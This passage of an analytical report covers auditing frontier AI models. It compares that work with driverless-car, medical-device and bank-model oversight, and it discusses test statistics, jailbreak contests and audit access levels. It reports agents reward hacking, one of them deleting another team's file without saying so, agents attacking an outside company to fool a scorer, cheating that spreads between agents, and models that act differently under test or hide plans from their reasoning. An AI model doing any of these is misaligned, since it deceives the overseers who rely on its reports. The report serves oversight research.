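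The update did not solve the problem. New recall documents list eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A day later, another Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

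On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, but not on other streets. A department spokesperson told KQED that the freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. The requirements for returning to California's freeways are reasonably clear. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

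The cars had been on roads that their permit allowed. A freeway lane can be open at ten in the evening and full of workers an hour later, so a limit such as "open lanes only" depends on the car detecting the cones, which is what failed. The DMV replaced it with a much cruder limit that Waymo can enforce with a map. Trips take longer as a result, and some of the weakness remains because city streets also have cones and police officers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a second November recall over how the cars respond to people directing traffic at intersections. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on November 6, after a collision.

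Restricting use while engineers work on a repair is common. When Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May because they might drive into standing water, it tightened weather limits as an interim remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). For the problem with closed freeway lanes, restricting use was still the only remedy at the end of November.

### Who noticed the problem

Waymo's staff, members of the public and regulators all helped identify the problems. The company's Field Safety Committee met the day after the May incidents, and according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, the company said it had "proactively notified" state and federal regulators. Barmann reports that a passenger also posted a video in May of a Waymo speeding through cones and past police. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another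 driver filmed the car on Interstate 280 in November. The recall filings and press reports do not credit an outside auditor with finding any of these problems.

An auditor might have helped most in October. By then Waymo had told NHTSA that it had a remedy, and the main question was whether the remedy worked. If Waymo's staff recognised the closed-lane incidents as they happened, an auditor with little knowledge of machine learning could have read the incident log and asked, after the third or fourth, why the cars were still on freeways. If staff identified the incidents only after November 9, the auditor would have had to search the driving records, which would have been much more work.

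NHTSA has also opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into Waymo cars passing school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to prevent this, but most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal. A company's claim to have fixed a safety problem therefore needs its own evidence.

Driverless cars are comparatively easy to monitor in this way. Waymo owns the whole fleet and can update or withdraw it, and a car on the wrong side of a line of cones is easy to spot. The DMV could act within two days of the November 9 incident in Burlingame, when the three cars entered the closure, because Waymo needed a DMV permit to operate. Illinois officials will have no such power over a frontier model after a bad audit.

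### The intended use of a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assesses a medical device for an intended use, which it infers largely from what the manufacturer says the device is for. The manufacturer also specifies which disease and patients the device is meant for. Higher-risk devices generally need more evidence. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

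The FDA can limit its authorisation of a medical device to a narrow use. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, only for use with a particular camera and on adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no existing diagnosis of the eye disease. The supporting study covered 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not.

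Those figures are little evidence of how well the program works for other patients. The intended use excluded pregnant women, for example, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy. For patients within the intended use, the program's output is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist, who is the fallback, or to test again in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor. No one had to establish whether IDx-DR could detect glaucoma or anything else an eye photograph might show, because its maker did not claim that it could.

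A company generally cannot promote a medical device for a use that the FDA has not authorised, but a doctor may decide to use it that way for a particular patient. A robotaxi with the wrong map will not take a passenger onto the freeway, whereas a medical device's limits depend on clinic staff reading the label and following it.

Monitoring is also harder. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. But if the program wrongly clears a patient, the clinic may have no reason to suspect an error until the patient's sight gets worse, and even then the doctor may not connect the worsening sight to the program's error.

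The government again does the checking, though manufacturers of some low- and moderate-risk devices can pay an accredited private organization to do the first review. The FDA still makes the final decision.

### Approving changes before the manufacturer makes them

A manufacturer usually needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is inconvenient for makers of software that can be improved by retraining it on new data. In 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA express authority to approve predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices.

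The manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, the protocol for developing and testing each one, and the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and combined. The manufacturer must specify in the protocol, in advance, what result counts as a pass.

Suppose a company sells eye-screening software that works with one camera and wants to add a second. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on photographs from the new camera and test it on 600 patients whose images it kept out of the training data. If the software still found at least 87% of the serious cases and wrongly flagged no more than 12% of healthy patients, the company could release the update without returning to the FDA. Otherwise, it would have to keep the old version or try again. If the company wanted the software to look for glaucoma too,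 the plan would not cover the change, and the FDA would have to review the new use.

Under such a plan, the FDA checks the rule for changing the device, and the company's staff check each change against it. FDA inspectors can examine the records later. This saves time without letting the company choose a convenient pass mark after seeing the results, as Halden could with its hacking threshold. It works because the company can list the likely changes and test each one against a single task. Doing the same for an update to a frontier model is much harder.

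### Independent validation inside banks

Banks rely on statistical models to estimate, for instance, how likely a borrower is to default. For 15 years, the main guidance on checking these models was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

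SR 11-7 called for each model to be validated by people who had not built it, did not use it and had no stake in the outcome. It also called for documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked and what its assumptions and limitations were. This was guidance, not law, but bank examiners did criticise banks that fell short.

Imagine a bank that has built a model of mortgage defaults from the records of salaried borrowers. The validation team finds that the model is accurate for salaried borrowers but underestimates defaults among the self-employed. The team documents this limitation, and the bank sends applications from self-employed people to a loan officer. A year later, 3% of salaried borrowers have defaulted, although the model predicted 2%. The bank can adjust the estimates by hand while its staff rebuild the model. Banks can spot such errors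 more easily than clinics can, because missed payments show up in their accounts.

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, which keeps much of the substance of the earlier guidance. Validation still covers a model's limitations as well as its reliability, and generally comes before first use. If a bank urgently needs a model that hasn't been validated, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank that wants to use a model for a new purpose should consider further analysis of that use.

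The new guidance also keeps "effective challenge", which means critical review by objective experts. These experts must know enough to find faults, be independent enough to report them, and have enough influence in the bank to get changes made. Halden's powerless safety executive would not meet the last requirement.

But the agencies have made the guidance less effective at holding banks to account. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise that failure to comply "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance also says that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on where the reviewers work in the organization. That is sensible up to a point, since a separate department can do careless work, but it also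 makes it easier for a bank to let colleagues of a model's builders check the model.

Banks therefore usually assign the checking to a separate team inside the firm, or at least to people with some independence from the builders. Internal auditors may review that team's work, and government examiners supervise the bank as a whole. Banks can also hire outside validators, but remain responsible for overseeing them.

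Vendors that sell models to banks may keep the code, data and methods secret, a problem AI auditors also face. The Federal Reserve still expects the bank to understand the model's design and data, and to compare its results with actual outcomes. Its guidance does not explain how a bank can understand the model if the vendor refuses to cooperate. The bank can compare results with outcomes without the vendor's help, but only by testing the model on past cases or after starting to rely on it.

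SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". In a footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their existing risk management to decide how to control such systems. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them. For now, banks have more detailed federal guidance for a traditional credit model than for a chatbot that helps staff decide on loans.

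### The common parts and the missing private auditor

| | Driverless cars in California | AI-enabled medical devices | Bank models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described use | Roads and driving conditions in the permit | Purpose, patients and equipment on the label | Purpose stated when the bank develops the model |
| Evidence within it | The company's application, tests and driving records | Clinical study or comparison with an existing device | Validation, generally before first use |
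| Monitoring at its edge | Incident records, recalls and complaints | Reports of injuries and malfunctions | Comparison of predictions with results |
| Fallback outside it | The car stops, or the company keeps it off certain roads | A doctor's judgment | Manual adjustment or a staff decision |
| Main checker | State government before use; state and federal government afterwards | Federal government, with private first reviews of some devices | Separate team inside the bank, under government supervision |

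No private third party makes the final decision in any of these systems. AV STEP would have given private assessors a regular role in federal oversight of cars, but they would still have reported to NHTSA. Private auditors would therefore have to do more under the Illinois audits and the FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessments than their counterparts do in cars, medical devices and banking, and with less information. For example, an FDA reviewer can reject a study because it tested the wrong patients, while a frontier auditor first has to find out who uses the model and for what.

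The older regulatory systems also give companies a reason to describe their products honestly. A manufacturer that claims a wider use can sell to more customers but has to produce more evidence. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, can sell it for nearly every use without making a separate safety case for each.

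## Setting and testing a safe limit for a general-purpose model

Waymo can mark on a map the roads its cars may use, and the maker of IDx-DR could specify the camera and patients its system was meant for. A frontier developer has no comparable boundary to set, because people ask the same model for a sonnet, a diagnosis, a tax return or working attack code, and other companies build it into products where it may edit files or browse the web unsupervised for hours. Restricting the model to a list of permitted requests would defeat its purpose, since customers pay for a model that can handle tasks nobody listed in advance.

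It is also hard to tell from a single request whether a user has gone beyond the safe limit, whereas a car's sensors can detect fog. A nurse, a student and someone planning an attack might all use the same words to ask how a bacterium resists antibiotics.

### What developers limit instead

Developers mostly limit dangerous abilities and people's access to them. They start with capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability set out in their safety frameworks. Below a threshold, the developer can argue that the model is safe however users behave and even if someone defeats its filters, because it cannot help anyone enough to matter. This argument may not hold for long, since the next model will probably be more capable.

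Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to rely on safeguards. The developer may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second program that blocks harmful exchanges, ban accounts that repeatedly make such requests, and protect the weights against theft.

Developers also restrict how their models are used. Their terms of service may forbid weapons work, and they may reserve some abilities for vetted customers such as virology laboratories. The July 2026 House text of the FRONTIER Act would make developers publish each new model's intended use and any general restrictions on it, much like the label on a medical device. But anyone can break a chatbot's terms by typing a sentence, and the developer may never find out.

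A capability threshold does not cover what a model tends to do without being asked. A test of hacking ability could have shown that OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face, but not that they would attack an outside company to fool a scoring program.

### One threshold, from wording to decision

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it can give novices (people with a basic technical background in the subject) meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. OpenAI promises not to release a model at this level until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

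Because the baseline year is fixed, small increases in help add up. If OpenAI compared each model only with the chatbots already on sale, each might add a little help without exceeding the limit, even though novices could do far more than a few years earlier. "Meaningful" is less precise, because the framework gives no number for how much more likely a novice must be to succeed.

Testers cannot responsibly ask novices to make a pathogen with a model's help, so they use substitutes. The Frontier Model Forum describes one called a bottleneck assessment. Experts first identify the steps that usually stop people from making a biological weapon, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Testers then ask the model questions about those steps. A model that does badly on all of them probably cannot guide a novice through the work. A model that does well might still be little help to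 someone who lacks laboratory skill or good equipment, so a high score is weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety.

A low score is reliable only if the testers elicited the model's best performance. According to the Forum, repeat tests have shown that small changes in a question's wording can change a model's results, and so can the settings that control how random its answers are. The Forum also warns against questions so hard that a model could fail them and still be dangerous, and against tests that assume every user has the same level of skill.

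Chance also matters when a score is close to the threshold. Halden, the invented developer from earlier sections, promised extra safeguards for any model that solved more than 60 of 100 hacking exercises, and its first model solved 52. If the exercises were a random sample from a much larger set of similar ones, the model's true success rate on the full set could plausibly be from about 42% to 62%. Halden kept its promise, but its test could not rule out a true success rate slightly above 60%.

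At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools, and treated it as having High biological capability. The company said it did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It therefore added safeguards, including an automated monitor that picked out conversations about biology and a second that judged whether the answers were dangerous.

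Another company could have decided that the same scores did not prove the system had crossed the threshold, and released it without those safeguards. A compliance auditor might have had to pass both companies, because each had run its tests and made the judgment its framework required.

According to the Forum, whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how the developer will release the model and on the wider risks at the time. The FRONTIER Act's July text tries to set a general rule.

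### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risks

An independent verification organization (IVO) would hold very large developers to a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation good enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

Suppose Halden, now a very large developer, has a model that its customers would value at $20 billion a year. One IVO estimates that each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. If it values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 million a year, and the benefits are 200 times that. Another IVO thinks the chance is 1 in 100 and that the attack would kill a million people. At the same value per life, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, five times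 the benefits. Both IVOs have applied the definition correctly, and neither has a record of similar attacks to help settle the disagreement.

To estimate the risk, an IVO would need to know how many people are likely to attempt such an attack, how far they would get without the model, how much the model would help them, and how often the safeguards would stop them. The IVO could test the safeguards and get some evidence about how much the model helps. Estimating the number of attackers would probably require intelligence that a private company does not have.

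The benefits are also hard to estimate. If Halden's model disappeared while a rival sold a nearly identical one, Halden's customers could switch and would lose far less than $20 billion. But attackers could switch too, which would reduce the risk attributable to Halden. The definition does not specify whether an IVO should assume that rivals' models remain available when it estimates what would happen without Halden's model.

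Read literally, the standard could let a developer leave out cheap safeguards. If the first IVO is right, the benefits of Halden's model exceed its risks by so much that Halden could pass without adding a $1 million filter that would halve the danger. An engineer would normally ask whether each further precaution is worth its cost. The IVO could still recommend the filter, but Halden could reply that it had already met the standard.

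The definition also counts every kind of benefit but only catastrophic risks. An IVO could count the time a model saves office workers without having to count the money it helps fraudsters steal. A more useful model could also pass with more catastrophic risk, even though many of the people exposed to that risk would never use the model.

Regulators have good reasons to consider a model's benefits when they set a safe limit. Hospitals may use a frontier model to find drugs, and software companies may use it to fix security flaws, so blocking it can also lead to deaths. No capable general-purpose model could satisfy a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk, since no one can prove that the risk is zero.

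### Would two auditors agree?

Two IVOs would probably agree about extreme cases, such as a model that gives weapon-making instructions to anyone who asks. They would have trouble agreeing about the cases in between. Under the July text, they have considerable freedom to disagree, because each organization applying for a licence proposes its own tests, measurements and methods. The Under Secretary must find every part of a plan adequate, but could approve two plans that lead to different verdicts on the same model.

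The Under Secretary could reduce the disagreement through the minimum requirements for assessments that the bill calls for. These could set the value of a life, as federal agencies do when they weigh the costs of a new regulation, and specify which alternatives to compare a model with. IVOs could still disagree about the probability of an attack, which accounted for a tenfold difference between the two IVOs in Halden's case. Officials could give every IVO the same estimate, but any error in it would then affect every assessment.

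The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which could expose careless work. But the section on assessments has no rule for choosing between the findings of two careful IVOs that reach opposite conclusions.

Experience would correct mistakes only slowly. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified are found not to have achieved acceptable levels of mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to act. But a model with a 1-in-100 annual chance of causing a disaster would cause none in most years, so an IVO that approved it would usually look competent.

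IVOs could agree more easily on narrower questions: whether a filter blocks what the developer claims it blocks, whether a new model gives novices more help than the last one, or whether the developer has left out a cheap precaution its rivals use. The answers would give the Under Secretary something to check, though they would not establish that benefits outweigh risks.

### What a run of clean tests can support

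An auditor can measure how often a safeguard fails in testing. Even if it never fails, the auditor cannot conclude that the failure rate is zero, because the test may have been too short to catch a rare failure.

Let *p* be the probability that the model fails in any one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds in another, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* passes and no failures. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

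(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3, and *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

To claim with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time, an auditor needs 300 trials without a failure by the approximation, or 299 by the exact equation. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. A model that failed 1% of the time would still get through 299 trials without a failure, and wrongly pass, about one time in 20.

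The table shows how many trials without a failure a developer would need to support stronger claims, and how many daily failures each claimed rate would mean for a service handling 100 million requests a day.

| Failure rate | Clean trials needed to support a lower rate | Failures a day at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 100 |
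| 1 in 100 million | about 300 million | 1 |

A one-in-a-million failure rate would therefore mean about 36,500 failures a year. People could tolerate that many slightly wrong recipes, but if each failure gave usable instructions for making a pathogen, a single day's worth would be far too many.

If the model fails once during the test, the auditor cannot let the developer fix that answer and count the others as a clean run. With one failure, the auditor needs 473 trials in total to support the claim that the model fails less than 1% of the time. If the developer changes the model after the failure, the test should start again because the earlier trials were run on a different model.

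Testers also have to recognise each failure. A person checking one answer a minute would need about 25 working years to get through 3 million, so testers use other AI models as monitors, but these make mistakes. If a monitor catches only half of the failures, 3 million trials with no detected failures support an upper bound of two failures per million trials.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that staff took the sensible precaution of testing their monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. They still treat the rates it finds as lower bounds. NIST, the federal standards institute that houses CAISI, had people confirm the cheating that its own tool detected in tests of AI agents, but warns that the tool may have missed other cases. Having people check the detected cases removes false positives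 but doesn't find the cheating that the tool missed.

### How many miles without a death?

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them.

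Waymo has since covered about that distance with paying passengers. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only to a record with no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate as low as the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's evidence about injury crashes is much stronger because they are much more common.

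The 82% figure is an average over the roads where Waymo chose to drive and over many versions of its software. Even a few serious crashes in the closed freeway lanes that its cars entered in 2026 would hardly have changed an average over 270 million miles. But a passenger on a freeway at night, or a worker repairing the road, needs to know the risk in those conditions.

An AI service with 100 million requests a day receives 275 million in less than three days, so its developer has enough trials but has difficulty finding out what happened afterward. Police record fatal car crashes, but a person who got dangerous help from a chatbot will not report it. If the monitor missed that conversation, the developer will count it as a success.

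### When the tests do not resemble use

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kind of trial that the auditor ran. If an auditor draws 3 million requests at random from a developer's traffic and finds no failures, the bound covers similar traffic, but not next month's traffic if the developer has since let the model run code or opened the service to a new country. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

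Trials may also be less independent than they look. Suppose an auditor writes 500 dangerous questions and has a program reword each one 6,000 times, for a total of 3 million trials. A model that refuses one version of a question will probably refuse most of the others, so the auditor may have learned little more than 500 independent trials would show. Those would support a bound of 0.6%. An auditor who reported a bound of one in a million would overstate the evidence by a factor of 6,000.

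Independence can fail even more badly when AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The experiments studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat they saw was labeled "accepted", 94% cheated.

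Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

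An auditor who tested agents one at a time could correctly report that they seldom cheated and still badly underestimate how much a team would cheat. One agent's early cheating can influence many others, so a team of 256 agents does not provide 256 independent trials. To use the 3/*n* formula, the auditor would have to count each team run as a single trial. Showing that fewer than 1% of teams develop a cheating problem would then take 299 runs without one, using 76,544 agents in total.

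OpenAI's agents shared a message board before and during the attack on Hugging Face, so this problem already matters outside experiments. Vaid's results concern particular tasks and do not show how fast cheating would spread in every team, but they are reason enough to test agents in the groups a company plans to deploy.

### When someone is looking for the failure

Ordinary users come across failures by accident, but attackers search for them and reuse what works. So a one-in-a-million failure rate on ordinary requests is no protection if a failing request is easy to find and someone posts it online.

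In November 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan held a public contest in which people tried to bypass AI models' safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, averaging about 133 successes each. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

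The arithmetic used for clean tests also applies to repeated attacks. If each attempt on the best-defended model had an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 attempts and a 95% chance in about 1,000. A determined person could make 1,000 attempts in a few weeks, or much faster with a program. Real attempts are not independent, since skilled attackers learn from their failures and most of the contestants never succeeded, so the average overstates the danger from a typical user and understates it from an expert.

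Gray Swan also tests safeguards against biological misuse, using both single-message attacks and longer conversations. The safeguards failed in 2.9% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of attempts on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A customer could reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra was better defended against these attacks. An IVO applying the FRONTIER Act would need to know more, including whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon and whether the developer would have noticed and banned the account after ten attempts.

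For risks like these, an auditor can learn more from the effort an attack takes than from a failure rate. If an auditor reports that four experts needed three weeks to find a method that worked, a second team can challenge that result by finding one in two days. The result still describes only those four experts, and a hostile government could assign 40 to the same task.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

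Checking billions of answers before releasing a model is impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) note that a model can answer the same question differently each time. Each question therefore has its own probability of producing a particular harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. This probability is tiny for most questions but much higher for a few, and those few account for much of the danger when millions of people use the model.

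The tester first defines the harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and then estimates the elicitation probability of each of, say, 1,000 questions. One way is to ask each question many times. If the tester is looking for a specific answer, they can instead multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word of that answer. This can reveal a one-in-a-billion chance without asking a billion times, but it requires access to those probabilities, which a developer may not offer.

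Next the tester looks at how the highest probability grows with the number of questions. The highest among 1,000 questions will usually exceed the highest among 100. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern, so the tester can use it to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of questions. Engineers similarly use a few decades of river records to estimate the worst flood in a century.

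The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as the researchers had tested. A developer could test 1,000 questions and forecast the worst answer among a million, which is far less work than checking a million answers. But a service with 100 million requests a day would exceed a million within about 15 minutes.

The method saves work by assuming that the pattern continues beyond the data, which may not hold when conditions change. For example, 1,000 questions in English may be a poor guide to requests in a language in which the model has hardly learned to refuse. The method also covers only the behaviour that the tester defined, so a forecast about dangerous chemicals would have given OpenAI no warning that its agents would set up a message board. A forecast based on ordinary questions also does not apply to attackers, who deliberately choose the more dangerous ones.

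The method is therefore more useful for warning of danger than for showing that a model is safe. If a test of 1,000 questions predicts that several of a million users will get weapon-making instructions, the developer has a good reason to delay the release. A prediction that no users will get them does not rule out dangers that the questions did not represent.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan also published rates of reward hacking in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

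The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

The rates are good evidence that some models cheat much more than others on these tasks, because a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is very unlikely to be chance. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them, which makes the comparison more trustworthy but prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios resemble their own work.

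Each rate is also an average over the 25 scenarios. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, but a company that used it mainly for that task could expect it to cheat one time in five. An auditor would need the results for each scenario and enough runs to tell a real weakness from bad luck, and five runs of a variant are too few.

Small changes in the instructions can also alter the rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 records checked for cheating. A detailed warning that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the computers that ran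 the test.

Cheating also affects capability thresholds. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. If Halden's model had cheated on a third of its 52 successes, it would have solved only about 35 without cheating, and its score would overstate its skill at the exercises. That should not reassure Halden, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown a hacking ability that the exercises did not measure.

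Gray Swan's rate gives every run in which an agent cheats the same weight, whether the agent skipped a tedious step or deleted another team's work. A model could halve its rate by taking fewer harmless shortcuts and still be just as likely to do something destructive. An IVO weighing catastrophic risks would care mostly about the destructive cases, which may be too rare to turn up in 25 scenarios.

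## What an auditor can see of a system it did not build

Gray Swan was able to rank models by how often they cheated even though it did not know how their developers had built them. An auditor judging whether a particular safety claim is true usually needs to know more, but starts with far less information than the developer's staff have. The auditor did not choose the training data or watch the model change during training. A product that customers call "the model" may be several programs working together, and an auditor who does not know how many has to ask the company whose claim is being checked.

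An auditor can learn only a little from public documents. In the system card for GPT-5.6, a safety document about the model, OpenAI says that the training data came from the public internet, partners, users, trainers and researchers, and that it filtered the data for harmful content. A biologist could not tell from that description whether the model had learned from papers on dangerous viruses.

Suppose Halden, the invented developer, claims that its newest model refuses to help with biological weapons. This might be true of the chatbot on Halden's website but not of the version its researchers use. The chatbot might refuse because the model lacks the knowledge of biology to help, because Halden trained it to refuse, or because a separate filter blocks the answers. The reason matters because someone who stole the model's weights could run the model without the filter. Halden's staff can investigate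 all of this directly, but an auditor can investigate only what Halden's access terms allow.

### Black-box access: requests and answers

An auditor with black-box access can only send requests and read the answers. If the auditor sends 400 requests for help making a pathogen and the chatbot refuses them all, that is useful evidence, because an attacker using Halden's website has no better access. An auditor who chooses requests well can also learn a fair amount about a model's abilities. But the auditor still does not know why the chatbot refused the pathogen requests.

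*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors needed more than black-box access, which was all that most outside testers of the leading proprietary models had at the time. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and would benefit from deeper access.

Their main argument is that people can word a request in so many ways that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction and has to guess which matter. Black-box methods had already proved unreliable at finding backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. If Halden's model answered dangerous requests whenever they contained a certain string of characters, an auditor who sent 400 ordinary requests would almost certainly not discover this.

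The auditor also cannot test the parts of the product separately. If the filter produced all 400 refusals, the model behind it might still help anyone who got past the filter, and the auditor could not tell. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to handle them without correcting the underlying fault.

Google had taken the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The argument has some merit for source code, since the program that trains a model reveals little about what the model learned. But it does not apply to the weights, which contain what the model learned.

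Even simple querying can go wrong. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators have faced very low request limits, models that changed during a test, and providers that substituted weaker versions without notice when their computers were overloaded. If Halden substituted a weaker version halfway through the test, the 400 refusals would come from two different models.

### Grey-box access: reasoning and probabilities

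With grey-box access, the auditor can see some of the system's inner workings. The most useful part is often the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. If Halden's model works out most of a correct answer in its reasoning and then refuses the request, the auditor knows that a lack of knowledge was not what protected the public. If the model writes that the request looks like a test, its refusal is weaker evidence of how it treats real users.

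The auditor may also see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Suppose the model refused a request but, at the start of its reply, gave a 4% chance to words that would have begun a helpful answer. The model might then start to comply about once in every 25 times it received that request, and an auditor who asked only once could easily miss this.

Reasoning text can be misleading, though. If Halden penalised its model during training for writing about dangerous plans, the model may have learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning while still acting on them. The auditor cannot rule this out by reading more of the reasoning, so it has to ask Halden how it trained the model.

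Developers can give auditors a version of the model with its safeguards removed. If the released model refuses 400 test requests and this version answers 60 of them, the safeguards were responsible for those 60 refusals. The auditor can then concentrate on how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

The names of the access levels do not have fixed meanings. Casper and colleagues count retraining a model as white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list custom retraining among extras that may come with any level. A reader therefore learns more from a list of what the auditor could do than from the name of the access level.

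### White-box access: the model's weights

An auditor with white-box access can examine a model's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a request. The auditor can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would raise or lower the probability of a particular answer. A program can use the gradients to search step by step for wording that makes the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. This is much more efficient than guessing, so a failed search is better evidence that the refusals are robust.

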